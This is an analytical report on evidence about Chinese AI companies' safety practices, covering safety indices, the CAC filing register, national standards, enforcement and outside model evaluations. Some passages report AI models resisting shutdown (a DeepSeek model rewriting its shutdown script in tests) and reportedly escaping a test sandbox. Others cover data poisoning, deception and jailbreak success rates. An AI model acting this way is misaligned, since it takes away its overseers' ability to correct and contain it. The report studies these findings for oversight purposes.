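The ratings of companies that have published frameworks also need care. The Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2025), a table from the previous edition of the index, rated xAI's framework as "substantially implemented" based on the company's own survey response. xAI did not answer the 2026 survey, and the institute's staff then rated its framework as "in progress". Because the higher rating relied on xAI's own account, the drop does not necessarily mean that its practices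 changed.

CAICT's January 2026 report gives Chinese readers an incomplete account of what companies agreed to in Seoul. CAICT wrote that signatories promised to develop frontier AI responsibly and to complete specified tests before release, but left out the risk thresholds and published frameworks they also agreed to.

### How the Future of Life Institute grades companies

The Future of Life Institute publishes its index twice a year. For the Summer 2026 edition, its staff collected evidence on 37 indicators in six domains. On 20 April they sent each company a 35-question survey. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered, while Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not.

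Seven outside experts then graded the companies, each only in the domains that fitted their expertise. They could give more weight to the indicators they considered most important. The Institute averaged their grades in each domain, then averaged the six domain scores to get an overall score between 0 (F) and 4.3 (A+).

| Domain | Anthropic | Z.ai | Alibaba Cloud | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|
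| Risk assessment | C+ | F | F | F |
| Current harms | B- | C- | C- | D- |
| Safety frameworks | B- | D- | D- | F |
| Existential safety | D+ | F | F | F |
| Governance and accountability | B | F | D- | F |
| Information sharing | B+ | D | D | D- |
| Overall | 2.66 (C+) | 0.88 (D-) | 0.87 (D-) | 0.47 (F) |

The difference between Z.ai's and Alibaba Cloud's scores is too small to mean anything. Both companies scored well below Anthropic, which came first, and trailed it in every domain. Z.ai's and DeepSeek's grades have both fallen from a D in the previous edition.

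Nationality doesn't explain the results very well. xAI, an American company, scored 0.65, below Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, even though it has published a safety framework and they have not. Mistral came last with 0.33.

All three Chinese companies got their best grade for current harms, Alibaba and Z.ai by a clear margin. This domain relies heavily on safety benchmarks, which outsiders can run without the company's help. The companies did worst where the reviewers depended on published documents. These grades could mean that the companies do more about safety than they write down, or that they train their models to refuse bad requests and do little else.

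The Institute acknowledges that companies control what they disclose, which makes it hard to tell poor transparency from poor strategy and implementation. It also can't verify companies' claims, so it has to assume their official reports are truthful. DeepSeek's score of 0.47 is therefore good evidence that the company discloses little, but much weaker evidence about its internal practices.

The reviewers sometimes disagreed about how to treat missing information. Some found "not much to evaluate" in governance at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, while others pointed out that there were also no reports of these companies punishing whistleblowers. Alibaba Cloud got a slightly better governance grade than Z.ai despite a documented case of retaliation against an employee who had reported a sexual assault. With evidence this thin, readers can infer little about how the companies are run from the difference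 between an F and a D-.

### Is the index fair to Chinese companies?

To make the comparison fair, the Institute's staff gave reviewers a summary of Chinese regulation, with notes on the laws, standards and drafts relevant to each domain. They explained that American developers tend to make voluntary commitments, while Chinese developers more often respond to draft laws and government standards. The staff let the reviewers judge which kind of promise a company is more likely to keep, because the answer is not obvious.

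This is better than judging Chinese companies as if they operated in California, but it changes what the score means. The Institute says that the ratings of all three companies largely reflect Chinese regulation and not their own leadership on safety, so part of Z.ai's 0.88 is due to government rules. Regulation also helped more in some areas than in others. In risk assessment, the Institute's staff found no binding national rule on frontier risks, and all three companies got an F.

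The choice of indicators is another difficulty. One indicator asks whether a company has reported to a scheme run for the G7, a group of rich democracies that excludes China. The staff noted that the Chinese companies are not based in a G7 country, and it would be unreasonable to mark them down much for not reporting. None of the 37 indicators covers the closest Chinese equivalent, the disclosures on CAICT's site. Those disclosures deserve only modest credit while nobody verifies them, but the same is true of much of what American companies say about themselves.

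Answering the Institute's survey is also an indicator, so a company that ignores it can lose out twice, because reviewers don't have its answers and can also mark it down for not taking part. A company may have an innocent reason for not answering, such as a Chinese company not wanting to discuss its internal rules with a foreign campaign group. American companies have ignored the survey too. The Future of Life Institute's *FLI AI Safety Index Survey Engagement* (2025) shows that Zhipu, as Z.ai was then called, answered in July 2025, when Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta did not. DeepSeek did not answer either round of the survey.

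A smaller concern is that one of the seven reviewers, Yi Zeng, may have a conflict of interest. He runs the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, and AI Frontiers lists him among the leaders of CnAISDA, the body behind the July 2025 framework that counted slightly in the Chinese companies' favour. The Future of Life Institute says it chose reviewers without conflicts of interest, but it keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether he graded these companies or how generously. However, most of the other reviewers work at universities in North America and Britain, and the panel would know much less about China without him.

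### SaferAI's checklist

SaferAI, a non-profit, rates companies' published safety frameworks. The Future of Life Institute used SaferAI's indicators for its own safety frameworks domain. The indicators cover how a company identifies risks, decides what level of risk is acceptable, reduces risks and assigns responsibility for them.

The second task is the most demanding. The company has to say how much risk it will accept and then turn that into the kind of measurable thresholds the Seoul commitments call for.

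When the Institute's staff applied this checklist to the July 2025 framework, they found almost nothing to cite. For acceptable risk, they could cite only the promise that companies will "proactively define realistic" baselines, and for measurable limits they wrote "Not Applicable".

Many Western frameworks also do poorly on this part of the checklist. The reviewers said that thresholds are rarely quantitative, so it is unclear what evidence would trigger stronger safeguards. xAI has set numerical limits for biological and chemical risks and for loss of control, but the reviewers considered its thresholds "effectively non-binding" because nobody has clear authority to act on them. To do better than its rivals, a Chinese company would need to state the score at which it would stop a release and name the person with the authority to stop it.

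SaferAI's ratings can confirm that a company's framework is weak. If a company has no framework, they show little more than that. The ratings also overlap with the index, because SaferAI gave the Institute the evidence behind them, although the Institute's reviewers did their own grading. If both organisations give a company a low mark for its framework, the two marks rest partly on the same evidence.

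### Why weakened promises are easier to see in the West

According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development if their models became too dangerous. Anthropic used to promise to pause on its own, but now promises only to consider a pause, depending on what its competitors do. OpenAI's framework lets it adjust its requirements if rivals release risky models without similar protections. Google DeepMind has in effect dropped the pause commitments in earlier versions of its framework.

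The reviewers criticized this harshly, and one said that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". They could do this because the companies had published successive dated versions of their frameworks that anyone could compare.

If a Chinese developer had an internal rule in 2025 against releasing models that could help make a biological weapon, and dropped it in 2026 because a competitor was catching up, outsiders would probably never find out. DeepSeek has published hardly any promises specific enough to break, so the absence of broken promises there is not reassuring.

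Published frameworks also don't prove good conduct. The Institute found a gap between what the leaders of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI say in public and what their companies do. Still, Anthropic got the best grade for its framework even after weakening it. The reviewers evidently preferred a detailed but weakened framework to none, which is a sensible preference for anyone trying to check a company.

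CAICT's disclosure site could eventually play a similar role in China. If companies update their entries each year and CAICT keeps the old ones, readers can see when a safety team disappears or a baseline becomes vaguer. If CAICT overwrites them, outsiders will have to rely on copies they saved themselves.

### Release decisions and safety departments in 2026

Some of the most interesting conduct, reported by Concordia AI, is too recent for the Summer 2026 index: the staged release of GLM-5.3, ByteDance's safety department, and Moonshot's curbs on using Kimi for hacking. The index doesn't grade ByteDance or Moonshot, so their measures would not have affected its scores anyway.

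Z.ai's staged release is potentially the strongest evidence of the three, because delaying a product costs a company money and gives competitors time. But companies also stage releases because they are short of computing power or want to build interest, so the reason Z.ai gave at the time matters, especially if it cited a test result. With an open-weight model, the key date is the day the weights go online, since the developer can't take them back. If Z.ai withheld the weights until it had finished a safety test, that would be good evidence that its testing can affect a release. If it only limited access to its own chatbot for a few weeks, the delay would be much weaker evidence.

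Moonshot's restrictions are easier to check from outside. A researcher can send the same hacking requests to Kimi before and after the change and compare the answers. This would show only whether the restrictions work on Moonshot's own service, so the researcher would also have to test the downloaded weights.

Moonshot's October measure is aimed at people who want to misuse Kimi K3, for example by asking it for malware. Given the timing, it may have been a response to reports in August that the model had got around a sandbox at the UK AI Security Institute, but blocking such requests would do little to prevent a model from breaking out of a test environment.

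ByteDance's new department fits the AIIA promise to set up a specialised team, which ByteDance's cloud company signed in December 2024. The Institute's reviewers gave Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud slightly better grades for having dedicated safety teams, and a similarly small increase in ByteDance's grade seems about right. The department may have the power to stop a launch, or it may mainly deal with regulators and write policies. It would help to know who runs it, whether that person reports to the chief executive or to the product team, and what kinds of specialists it hires. The best evidence of its influence would be a model that ByteDance delayed or changed because the department objected.

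## What official records show

Companies don't control what goes into official records as they do with their own disclosures. The most useful record for checking a Chinese AI developer is the CAC's register of generative AI services, because a company must file or register a public chatbot before legally launching it in China.

### How a company files a service

The duty to file comes from interim rules on generative AI that took effect in August 2023. It applies to public services with "public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capabilities", meaning roughly that they could influence what many people think or do. This covers a general chatbot but not a model that a company uses only internally, however capable it is.

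A company with its own model files the service with the national CAC through the local office. If an app calls a model that someone has already filed, its maker only has to register (登记) the app locally.

A company's main submission is a safety assessment. Under the national standard for these assessments, an assessor reads the company's internal rules and training records, reviews its banks of test questions, tries the service and interviews some of the staff. Regulators and outside evaluators can also use the standard, but companies are expected to do the assessments in-house. The company or its contractor therefore probably does most of the testing, and officials check the results.

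Local officials also coach applicants. In Beijing, one-to-one guidance helped cut the average filing time to two months, according to GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026). The city had filed 216 models by February 2026, more than anywhere else in the country. Coaching probably fixes some real problems, but it also means that a service can fail its first attempt without the public knowing.

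The CAC publishes a list of the services that succeed. Once an app is online, its maker must also display the model's name and filing or registration number. Outsiders can therefore match a chatbot to its entry, but they don't get the assessment report, the test questions or the scores.

The latest count is in the Cyberspace Administration of China's notice of 20 November, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). The earlier figures come from MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) and ABC Color's *China eleva a 1.245 los servicios de IA generativa registrados* (2026).

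| Date | Filed services | Registered apps and functions |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | 748 | 435 |
| End of August 2026 | 1,112 | 731 |
| 31 October 2026 | 1,245 | 955 |

Companies filed 497 services in the first ten months of 2026, compared with 446 in all of 2025. These are counts of services, not of models or companies, as ABC Color points out. One developer can have several entries, and its model can run inside other companies' products. For example, Apple won approval to launch its AI features in China using Alibaba's Qwen, according to the advocacy group Human Rights in China (HRIC, 2026).

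China has a separate, older filing system for algorithms. It covers recommendation algorithms that can influence public opinion, as Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China’s AI Governance* explains. Companies that generate synthetic text, images or voices, and those that supply the technology, may have to file there too, according to the law firm Han Kun's *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (2026). A company that announces it has "completed filing" could mean either system, so readers may want to check which.

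### What an entry proves

An entry is good evidence that a service passed the required assessment. It shows more than a signature on the AIIA pledge can, because it concerns a particular service and some testing must have taken place. But it does not show that anyone tested for frontier risks, since the standard does not require that.

An entry on the register doesn't show that officials have looked at the current version of the model. The standard requires companies to have a procedure for repeating their in-house assessment after important updates. The Cyberspace Administration of China recorded only one change to an existing entry in September and October 2026. Developers update their models far more often than that, so most updates probably don't appear on the register.

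The register is least informative about open-weight models. The standard defines a provider as someone who offers a service through an interface for users or other programs, which doesn't cover putting weights online for download. The closest rules are for models that run on phones, and they require the phone to screen the model's output, keep safety logs and receive regular updates. Someone who downloads an open model to their own server can leave out all of these measures. A chatbot's presence on the register is no evidence that officials reviewed the weights its developer released.

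Companies still find the rules demanding. The Star's *Move fast, but obey the rules* (2026) reported that when Zhipu filed for its Hong Kong listing, it warned investors about the burden of complying with half a dozen or more AI regulations and said regulators might not always find it compliant.

### The standard behind the assessment

Chinese regulators tend to write fairly general rules and leave the details to technical standards, according to the Carnegie Endowment. For generative AI, most of the detail is in GB/T 45654—2025, which took effect on 1 November 2025. In May 2026, CSET published an English translation of the final text, listed under its issuer as the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025). The "T" marks the standard as voluntary, but according to its introduction it supports filing, so a company that ignored it would have trouble getting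 approval.

Colville of the China Media Project based his reading of the AIIA pledge partly on three factual claims about this standard, which readers can check against its final text.

His first claim, that the standard lists 31 risks, is correct. Eight are violations of "core socialist values", nine are kinds of discrimination, five are commercial violations and seven are violations of other people's rights. The last two are inaccurate answers and unreliable answers in sensitive services such as medical information.

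He also wrote that the standard requires a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, updated at least once a month. The numbers are right, but "requires" is a little strong, because they appear in an annex that the Chinese original marks as 资料性 (for information). The main text mentions a question bank only as one example of a way to make a model safer. The main text does require at least 90% of the model's output to be free of the 31 risks, and it refers to the annex for the test method. In practice, a company that wants approval will probably build the bank.

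Colville's third claim was that 10 of the 17 companies that signed the AIIA pledge helped draft the standard. The lists of signatories and drafters support this. Baidu, Ant Group, iFlytek, DeepSeek, 360, China Mobile, 01.AI and MiniMax are on both, and Alibaba and Huawei took part through their cloud companies. China Telecom could count as an eleventh, since its AI subsidiary signed the pledge and its network security company worked on the standard. Tencent, ByteDance and Zhipu signed the pledge but are not among the drafters, so Colville's argument about what the drafters knew applies less directly to them.

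The annex also explains how to run the test. Assessors draw at least 1,000 questions from the bank and have people judge the answers, then do the same with software. At least 90% of the answers must pass each time. Separate tests check whether the model refuses at least 95% of the questions it should refuse and no more than 5% of those it should answer. The questions it should answer include some about China's political system, history and ethnic groups, so a company can't pass by making its chatbot refuse all political questions.

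A 90% pass mark is a weak safeguard against rare but severe dangers. The annex requires at least 50 questions on each of the first 17 risks, including promoting terrorism. In a bank of 2,000 questions, 50 is only 2.5% of the total, so a model could get all 50 terrorism questions wrong and still pass this test if it did well enough on the others. A regulator who noticed would presumably object.

The minimum numbers for all 31 risks add up to 1,130 questions, and the company can choose what the other 870 cover. It could use them to ask about pathogens and malware, or to add more questions about Taiwan.

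### Content control and frontier risks

The standard's requirements have several different aims, and it helps to separate them.

| Aim | Examples in the standard |
|---|---|
| Controlling content | Reject data sources with more than 5% "illegal and unhealthy" information; keep a list of at least 10,000 keywords; suspend users who repeatedly enter forbidden content |
| Protecting users and third parties | Get consent for personal data; respect copyright; limit use by minors; let users keep their input out of training |
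| Securing the service | Look for backdoors and flaws in code; watch for attacks through user input; keep training and live systems apart |
| Preventing help with weapons or cyberattacks | No named risk and no specific test |
| Preventing loss of control | No named risk and no specific test |

These groups overlap. A company could treat bomb instructions as either "promotion of terrorism" or a danger to someone's health, since both are on the list. Searching a model for backdoors (hidden triggers that change its behaviour) helps both with content control and with keeping AI under control. But nobody has to test whether a model can help a skilled person make a virus, or whether it would deceive its testers. The final standard omits even the vague clause on long-term risks that appeared in TC260's February 2024 requirements.

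A July 2026 study by the Resilience Innovation Lab and the Strategic China Policy Group concluded that China has increasingly built political requirements into its technical standards for generative AI. According to HRIC's summary, the standards treat content that departs from the party's version of events as a security risk, and companies restrict or remove it before anyone sees it.

The standard clearly supports the main point, since its list of risks begins with inciting people to subvert state power. "Increasingly" is harder to confirm from this one document, because the February 2024 requirements already had a similar list. When CSET compared the final version with an earlier draft, it singled out additions on personal information and copyright. The study may have found a stronger trend in other standards.

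HRIC also asked Kimi K3 to evaluate Xi Jinping and to explain what happened in Beijing on 4 June 1989. The model avoided both questions but readily evaluated Donald Trump when asked. One would expect this under the standard, although such refusals may have causes other than censorship rules. In July 2026, Meta's Oversight Board tested ten leading models, some from outside China. The models refused 34% of requests for political criticism involving restrictive countries and 14% of those involving more permissive ones.

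### What the rules ask of frontier developers

Zhang Linghan is well placed to explain Chinese AI rules. She runs an institute for AI law at the China University of Political Science and Law, led work on one of the expert draft laws, and is a named drafter of the generative AI standard. These roles also give her a stake in how people see the system.

Zhang described China's approach as "small, fast and targeted" in China Daily in April 2026. Regulators issue a limited rule for a particular problem, see how it works and refine it. She thinks this lets them keep up with the technology without holding back innovation, but she expects China to move towards a more comprehensive law.

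If she is right, a frontier developer's duties depend on its products rather than on a single list. A chatbot needs a filing, and generated images need labels. Since July 2026, a service that offers continuous emotional interaction has also had to follow the rules on AI companions. This matches Zhipu's description of half a dozen separate regulations.

Waiting for a visible problem before writing a rule works best for harms that regulators can see. Fake images and vulgar chatbots produce complaints, and a new rule can follow within a year or two. The approach is poorly suited to AI help with biological weapons, because there may be no warning until someone uses the weapon.

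One newer rule comes closer to frontier risks. In April 2026 the MIIT and nine other institutions finalised measures that require companies, universities and research institutes to set up AI ethics committees to review projects before they start. Some high-risk projects need a second review by experts. In the August 2025 draft, these included highly autonomous decision-making systems, according to Mondaq's article *2025年中国人工智能治理的关键进展*. Concordia AI found the final version largely in line with the draft, except that organisations can no longer skip the committee by arguing that conditions don't permit one.

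A committee's written decision on a named model would be strong evidence that a company had considered the risks before building it. Much depends on the supporting standards that CAICT and another standards institute plan to write on how to assess ethical risks and run the committees.

*Emergency response measures for catastrophic AI risk*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that China could easily go further, because its regulators already make companies follow content rules far more demanding than any in the United States and so have the authority and capacity to require tests for dangerous capabilities. The argument is convincing about authority but less so about capacity, because judging a test of biological knowledge takes different experts from judging a list of political keywords.

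Graylin and colleagues found that China's leading developers generally treat safety as a matter of compliance. Such companies have little reason to run tests that no regulator asks for, which makes the content of the rules more important.

### Penalties and campaigns

CSET doubted that China could enforce the stricter parts of the standard, given how fiercely its AI companies compete and how quickly they release new models. Enforcement records only partly address this doubt, since they show that regulators act often but mostly on content and missing filings.

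The CAC and its local offices carry out much of this activity in campaigns that concentrate on one problem for several months. A 2025 campaign against the abuse of AI had two stages. Officials first targeted the sources of abuse, including unfiled models and weak controls on training data, and then the use of AI for purposes such as rumours, pornography, impersonation and fake accounts.

Mondaq reports that the Shanghai CAC office worked with 15 large platforms, including Xiaohongshu, Bilibili and Pinduoduo. By June 2025 the platforms had removed more than 820,000 items, acted against over 1,400 accounts and taken down more than 2,700 AI agents. The same month, the office summoned the makers of Zhumengdao (筑梦岛), an app for chatting with virtual characters, because the characters had produced vulgar content. Such a summons is a formal warning and can come without a fine.

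By July 2026, the first stage of the next, larger campaign had dealt with more than 14,000 AI products and over 6 million pieces of illegal information, according to that month's issue of *人工智能月刊*, a digest by the law firm Merits & Tree. The product count is over six times the number of services and apps on the CAC's two lists that October. The comparison is rough, since "products" may include tiny apps and individual agents, but it suggests that many AI products reach users without appearing on either list.

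These totals show that officials were enforcing the rules, but not what share of companies follow them, because the CAC doesn't say how many products it checked. A rise from one campaign to the next could mean more violations, a wider search or a looser definition of a product.

Outsiders can learn more about a particular company from penalties. Mondaq found that most penalties in 2025 were for poor content control or failure to file or register. A developer reading this record would learn that an unfiled chatbot is risky, but would find little reason to fear a penalty for skipping a biological weapons test, which no binding national rule requires.

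The rules on reporting incidents have similar priorities. TC260's guidelines of September 2025 sort AI incidents into four grades. Mondaq's examples of serious incidents are grave violations of core socialist values and large data leaks. Companies should report such an incident to the authorities immediately if it happens five times within 24 hours, affects more than 10,000 users or might harm society. The last condition is broad enough to cover a model that escapes from its test environment. But reports to regulators aren't public records, so outsiders may not hear about them.

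### Labels on AI-generated content

Labelling is one of the few Chinese AI requirements that outsiders can check without anyone's cooperation. Since 1 September 2025, providers have had to give AI-generated content both a label that users can see or hear, such as a watermark reading "generated by AI", and a hidden, software-readable label in the file's metadata. The technical details are in GB 45438—2025, a mandatory standard (voluntary ones are marked "GB/T").

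According to Mondaq, China's main AI platforms introduced labels and published their methods once the rules took effect. In Shanghai, more than 30 companies tested whether they could recognise one another's hidden labels. This is decent evidence that the companies built labelling systems, although it comes from the companies themselves and from the regulator that organised the work.

Compliance was incomplete, at least among people who post content. The February 2026 issue of *人工智能月刊* noted that the CAC took action that month against false information that carried no AI label. Neither the enforcement notice nor the companies' own announcements show how much AI-generated content goes unlabelled.

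Compliance would not be difficult to check independently. A researcher could generate a few hundred images and videos with popular Chinese services, look for both kinds of label, and post the files on several platforms. Removing the metadata from some copies first would show whether the platforms detect AI-generated content without it. The results would give a compliance rate for each company, which can't be calculated from the CAC's totals.

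Good labeling results would show how well Chinese companies carry out a safety duty that is specific, mandatory and easy to inspect. They would be weak evidence about frontier safety, because a company can label every image correctly and never test its models for dangerous capabilities.

### What CnAISDA's resources suggest

Records about an organisation can also show what it is able to do. In June 2025 Singer and colleagues noticed that CnAISDA's listed address and telephone number were at Tsinghua University. They described a secretariat as something the association might create later. Analysts also noted that it had no Chinese-language website, no dedicated staff and no budget. These details supported the conclusion that CnAISDA was not set up to test models.

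CnAISDA may have no staff of its own, but it can still draw on many people at its member organisations. CAICT, Shanghai AI Lab and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence all evaluate models, some of them for catastrophic risks such as help with dangerous chemicals. Another member, the China Center for Information Industry Development, is the lead coordinator for more than 20 organisations, so it could provide office support without CnAISDA hiring anyone.

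These clues also go out of date. The address and telephone number are from mid-2025, and a new association can open an office or launch a website in a few weeks. Anyone who wants to use them as evidence about late 2026 should look at each one again:

- The contact page shows whether the address is still at Tsinghua. An archived copy can help to date a move.
- A website hosted in mainland China needs a registration number, usually printed at the foot of the page, and the public record for that number names the site's owner.
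- Job advertisements can show whether CnAISDA hires its own staff or relies on people employed by its members.
- Tender notices and members' published budgets may mention money for CnAISDA. If they don't, that is weak evidence, because the funding could be part of a larger item.

Official capacity grew most clearly at TC260 during 2026. The work plan for its new AI safety working group lists six priorities, including agent safety. That spring, TC260 published a 90-page report that identified 11 threats from agents and proposed eight new standards, six of them for the next one to two years. Concordia AI, which reported this, has since joined the working group, so it is no longer a fully independent observer of it.

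The report deals mainly with near-term problems such as data leaks and agents that use tools without permission. It also recommends limits on how far an agent can act alone and ways for people to intervene. If TC260 turns those recommendations into standards that the CAC uses for filing, a register entry will be better evidence about loss of control than it is now.

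## What tests of the models show

Outsiders can see from a register entry that a service passed its assessment, but not how well it did. If the model is open-weight, they can test it on their own computers. The downloaded weights don't change, so another team can repeat the test on the same model a year later.

In practice, a model's size limits who can run its weights. *AI Under Heaven—01*, a newsletter from the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, says Kimi K3 is too big for developers to run on their own devices. They have to use Moonshot's service or another company's. A government institute can probably rent enough computing power to run the weights itself, but few university researchers can.

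### The weights and the hosted service

A company can shape the answers on its chatbot's website by giving the model standing instructions, screening questions before the model receives them, and blocking or replacing answers afterwards. These controls don't come with the downloaded weights, so a model that refuses a request on its developer's website may comply on a private server.

Test results can differ greatly depending on whether a model has guardrails, meaning extra safeguards around it. Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) tested one DeepSeek model with and without them. In tests of whether the model would accept being switched off, it rewrote the shutdown script in 40% of relevant cases without guardrails and in 12% with them. A news report could quote either figure accurately, but readers would get a very different impression of the model depending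 on which one it used.

*Red Lines*, the CNAS report of June 2026, also notes that testers who use a developer's own service have no technical means of verifying that the model answering them is the one advertised, or that the company hasn't altered its answers. The company can also improve its filters the day after a critical report comes out, which is good for users but prevents anyone from repeating the original test.

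Comparing a model's answers on different hosts can help locate the cause of a behaviour. *Red Lines* cites research in which DeepSeek-V3's answers on Taiwan and the Tiananmen massacre followed the Communist Party's line even when the model ran on Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft had no obvious reason to add such answers, so they probably come from the model's weights.

Whether to test the hosted service or the open weights depends on the promise being checked. The AIIA signatories promised to monitor the systems their AI runs on, and it is fair to test that promise on the hosted service. They also promised "appropriate" safety measures when they open-source a model, and tests of the weights are more relevant to that promise.

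Testers can miss faults even when they have a model's weights, which are billions of numbers that nobody can read like ordinary program code. They find a hidden fault only if they happen to trigger it. Someone can plant such a fault by poisoning the training data, and the second update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) cites research suggesting that this takes relatively few resources, whatever the model's size.

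### CAICT's coding tests

In July 2025, CAICT tested 15 open-source coding models for accidental problems, such as faulty code, and for misuse, such as writing malware. Nine were Alibaba's Qwen models, four were Zhipu's GLM models and two were DeepSeek's, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. All three companies had signed the AIIA pledge seven months earlier. CAICT rated one model as a controllable risk, three as low risk, nine as medium and two as high.

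CAICT published the full results that November, and Concordia AI summarised them:

- When the models had to write code from a description, people without expertise got working attack code in 32.7% of attempts. In 9.5% of cases the code could do real harm without any changes.
- When the testers used more advanced ways of tricking the models, the models refused less than 40% of the time.
- When the task was to rewrite existing code for a malicious purpose, the models resisted 53.7% of the time.
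- When the models had to explain code, they made mistakes, but CAICT saw less potential for misuse.

These are poor results, and CAICT deserves some credit for publishing them about companies it works with. But all 15 models were Chinese, so the results don't show whether foreign coding models would have done better.

CAICT also didn't say which models got which rating. Only four models rated better than medium risk, so at least five of Alibaba's nine must have rated medium or high. The totals don't support a similar conclusion about the other two companies. For example, DeepSeek's two models could be the two high-risk ones, or both could be among the four with the lowest risk ratings.

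The anonymity of the results is odd, because anyone can download these models and CAICT didn't need the companies' permission to test them. CAICT may have wanted to preserve good relations, since it relies on the AIIA to get companies to take part in its evaluations. But customers can't use anonymous results to choose a safer model, and a company whose model does badly avoids public embarrassment.

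CAICT sometimes names the model it tested. CAICT and Ant Group tested the full-size DeepSeek R1 and found that 6% of its reasoning processes touched on sensitive categories, which CAICT called a new type of content risk. CAICT also reported that an unnamed Chinese reasoning model from 2025 produced harmful content at a rate 200% higher when people tried to induce it. That means the rate tripled, which could be a rise from 1% to 3% or from 20% to 60%.

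### Ding's correction

CAICT spreads its results across so many publications that even a specialist can miss some. In the summer of 2025, Jeffrey Ding reviewed three Chinese safety benchmarks and found CAICT's the best maintained, but he thought its scope had narrowed. The original April 2024 benchmark covered topics such as a model's "inclination for anti-humanity", while the May 2025 update reported only on hallucination, the tendency of models to make things up.

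He repeated this conclusion in ChinAI when he translated a CAICT report on safety governance. The only results from the benchmark he found in the report were again about hallucination, and all 15 models tested had a rate above 10%. Eight issues later, he wrote that he had been wrong and had missed the detailed assessments of coding models.

Ding's correction is fair, but it doesn't resolve all of his original worry. The coding tests show that CAICT still examines misuse, but not whether it still tests models for power-seeking or hostility to people, which were the most unusual parts of the 2024 benchmark. Establishing that CAICT had dropped those tests would require a complete list of what it has published since, and probably some of its unpublished work.

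Ding made the correction while writing about CAICT's 2026 evaluations, which the institute planned for June and July. These cover a wider range, including coding models, AI smartphones, platforms for developing models, and agents that automate security work. CAICT invited companies to register and said it would issue certificates and publicise the results. The certificates should make it easier to match results to companies. But companies that expect to fail can choose not to register, so good results from this round would be less informative than the mixed results of 2025.

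### Shanghai AI Lab's warning lines

Shanghai AI Lab tests for several of the dangers that CAICT's coding evaluation leaves out. Its first round of tests, in 2025, covered seven areas: cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, persuasion and manipulation, uncontrolled AI research, deception and scheming, self-replication, and collusion between models.

The lab uses two thresholds for each area. A model below the "yellow line" is in the green zone and needs only routine monitoring. If a model crosses that line, its developer should strengthen protections and control who can use it. If it crosses the "red line", the developer should suspend development, deployment or both. The lab found that all the recent frontier models it evaluated were in the green or yellow zones. The AIIA pledge has no such thresholds, though companies are not required to act on the lab's.

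The lab's safety group, AI45Lab, has since released an update called F1.5. The group added 17 complex scenarios to its hacking tests and looked at how agents change as they gain memory and tools on their own. It also found that when only 1% to 5% of the training data was contaminated, models became dishonest on unrelated subjects too, which suggests that a developer could create a deceptive model by accident.

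The hacking tests build on PACEbench, which the lab developed with Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences. In the original study of seven frontier models, some could exploit a single weakness, but they did much worse on networks with several machines, and none got past real defences such as a web application firewall. According to Concordia AI, the researchers concluded that the models did not yet pose a significant real-world threat. This conclusion dates from 2025 and is not reliable evidence about the models of late 2026.

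### How Concordia's risk index works

Concordia AI's monitoring platform, launched in November 2025, gives models a risk index in four domains: cyberattacks, biology, chemistry and loss of control. The index combines a capability score with a safety score. Capability benchmarks test tasks such as solving hacking exercises or correcting laboratory protocols, while safety benchmarks test behavior such as refusing harmful requests or answering honestly. More capability raises the index and more safety lowers it, so a weak model with no safeguards can have a lower risk index than a strong model with fairly good ones.

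Concordia's summary of its first report, *10 key insights from the frontier ai risk monitoring*, doesn't give the formula for the index, which greatly affects any percentage change. Suppose one model scores 60 out of 100 for capability and 80 for safety, and its successor scores 80 and 60. If the index multiplied the capability score by 100 minus the safety score, then divided by 100, it would rise from 12 to 32, or about 167%. If it averaged those same two numbers, it would rise from 40 to 60, or 50%.

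The first report covered models from 15 Chinese and American developers. Over the previous year, the highest risk index that any model had reached rose by 31% in cyberattacks, 38% in biology, 17% in chemistry and 50% in loss of control. These figures describe the riskiest model in each domain, not the typical Chinese one. The index for DeepSeek, Qwen and MiniMax models rose and then fell in the first three domains, while Tencent's Hunyuan rose steeply in biology. In loss of control, Concordia singled out the sharp rise for Grok, from the American company xAI.

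Most developers' models did poorly on tests of safeguards. On a test with 31 ways of getting around a model's refusals, only 40% of models scored above 80 out of 100, and only the GPT and Claude families did so consistently. Given one set of harmful biology questions, only 15% of models refused more than 80% of them.

In May 2026, Concordia AI reported that in the first quarter safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated. In August, it announced results from version 2.0 of its platform, in which the indices had risen severalfold, compared with rises of 17% to 50% in the first report. Models had become more capable in the meantime, but Concordia had also changed its platform, and new benchmarks or a new formula could account for part of the increase. Comparing the index of an old model, such as DeepSeek R1, under both versions would separate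 the two effects, because any rise in that model's index would come from the change in method.

### The test DeepSeek paid for

The most detailed outside evidence on a Chinese company's model is Concordia AI's assessment of DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813, which DeepSeek commissioned and Concordia published in November 2026. Concordia compared the model with the previous version, labelled 0424, and with GLM 5.3, Kimi K3 and OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Sol.

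In tests, the model could help users find and exploit software vulnerabilities but could not carry out a complete attack on a live target by itself. In biology, it beat human baselines on some benchmarks and might make certain sensitive laboratory work easier. It had only a limited ability to copy or improve itself. Its dangerous capabilities were below those of the best closed and open-weight models in all five areas tested, including manipulation.

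When attackers adapted their methods to the model's responses, its safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points on a 100-point scale. Adding guardrails recovered between 18.2 and 47.3 points, with the largest gain in biology. With the guardrails, the model was at least as safe as comparable open-weight models.

Concordia says that DeepSeek did not review, revise or veto the findings, and that the two agreed in advance on a fee that did not depend on the outcome. The report contains enough unfavourable findings to make this believable. Still, Concordia sells advice to AI developers, and embarrassing its first clients may make it harder to attract others. Concordia tested the model through an API, which lets other software use a hosted model. An outside team could check the result by running the same benchmarks on the weights.

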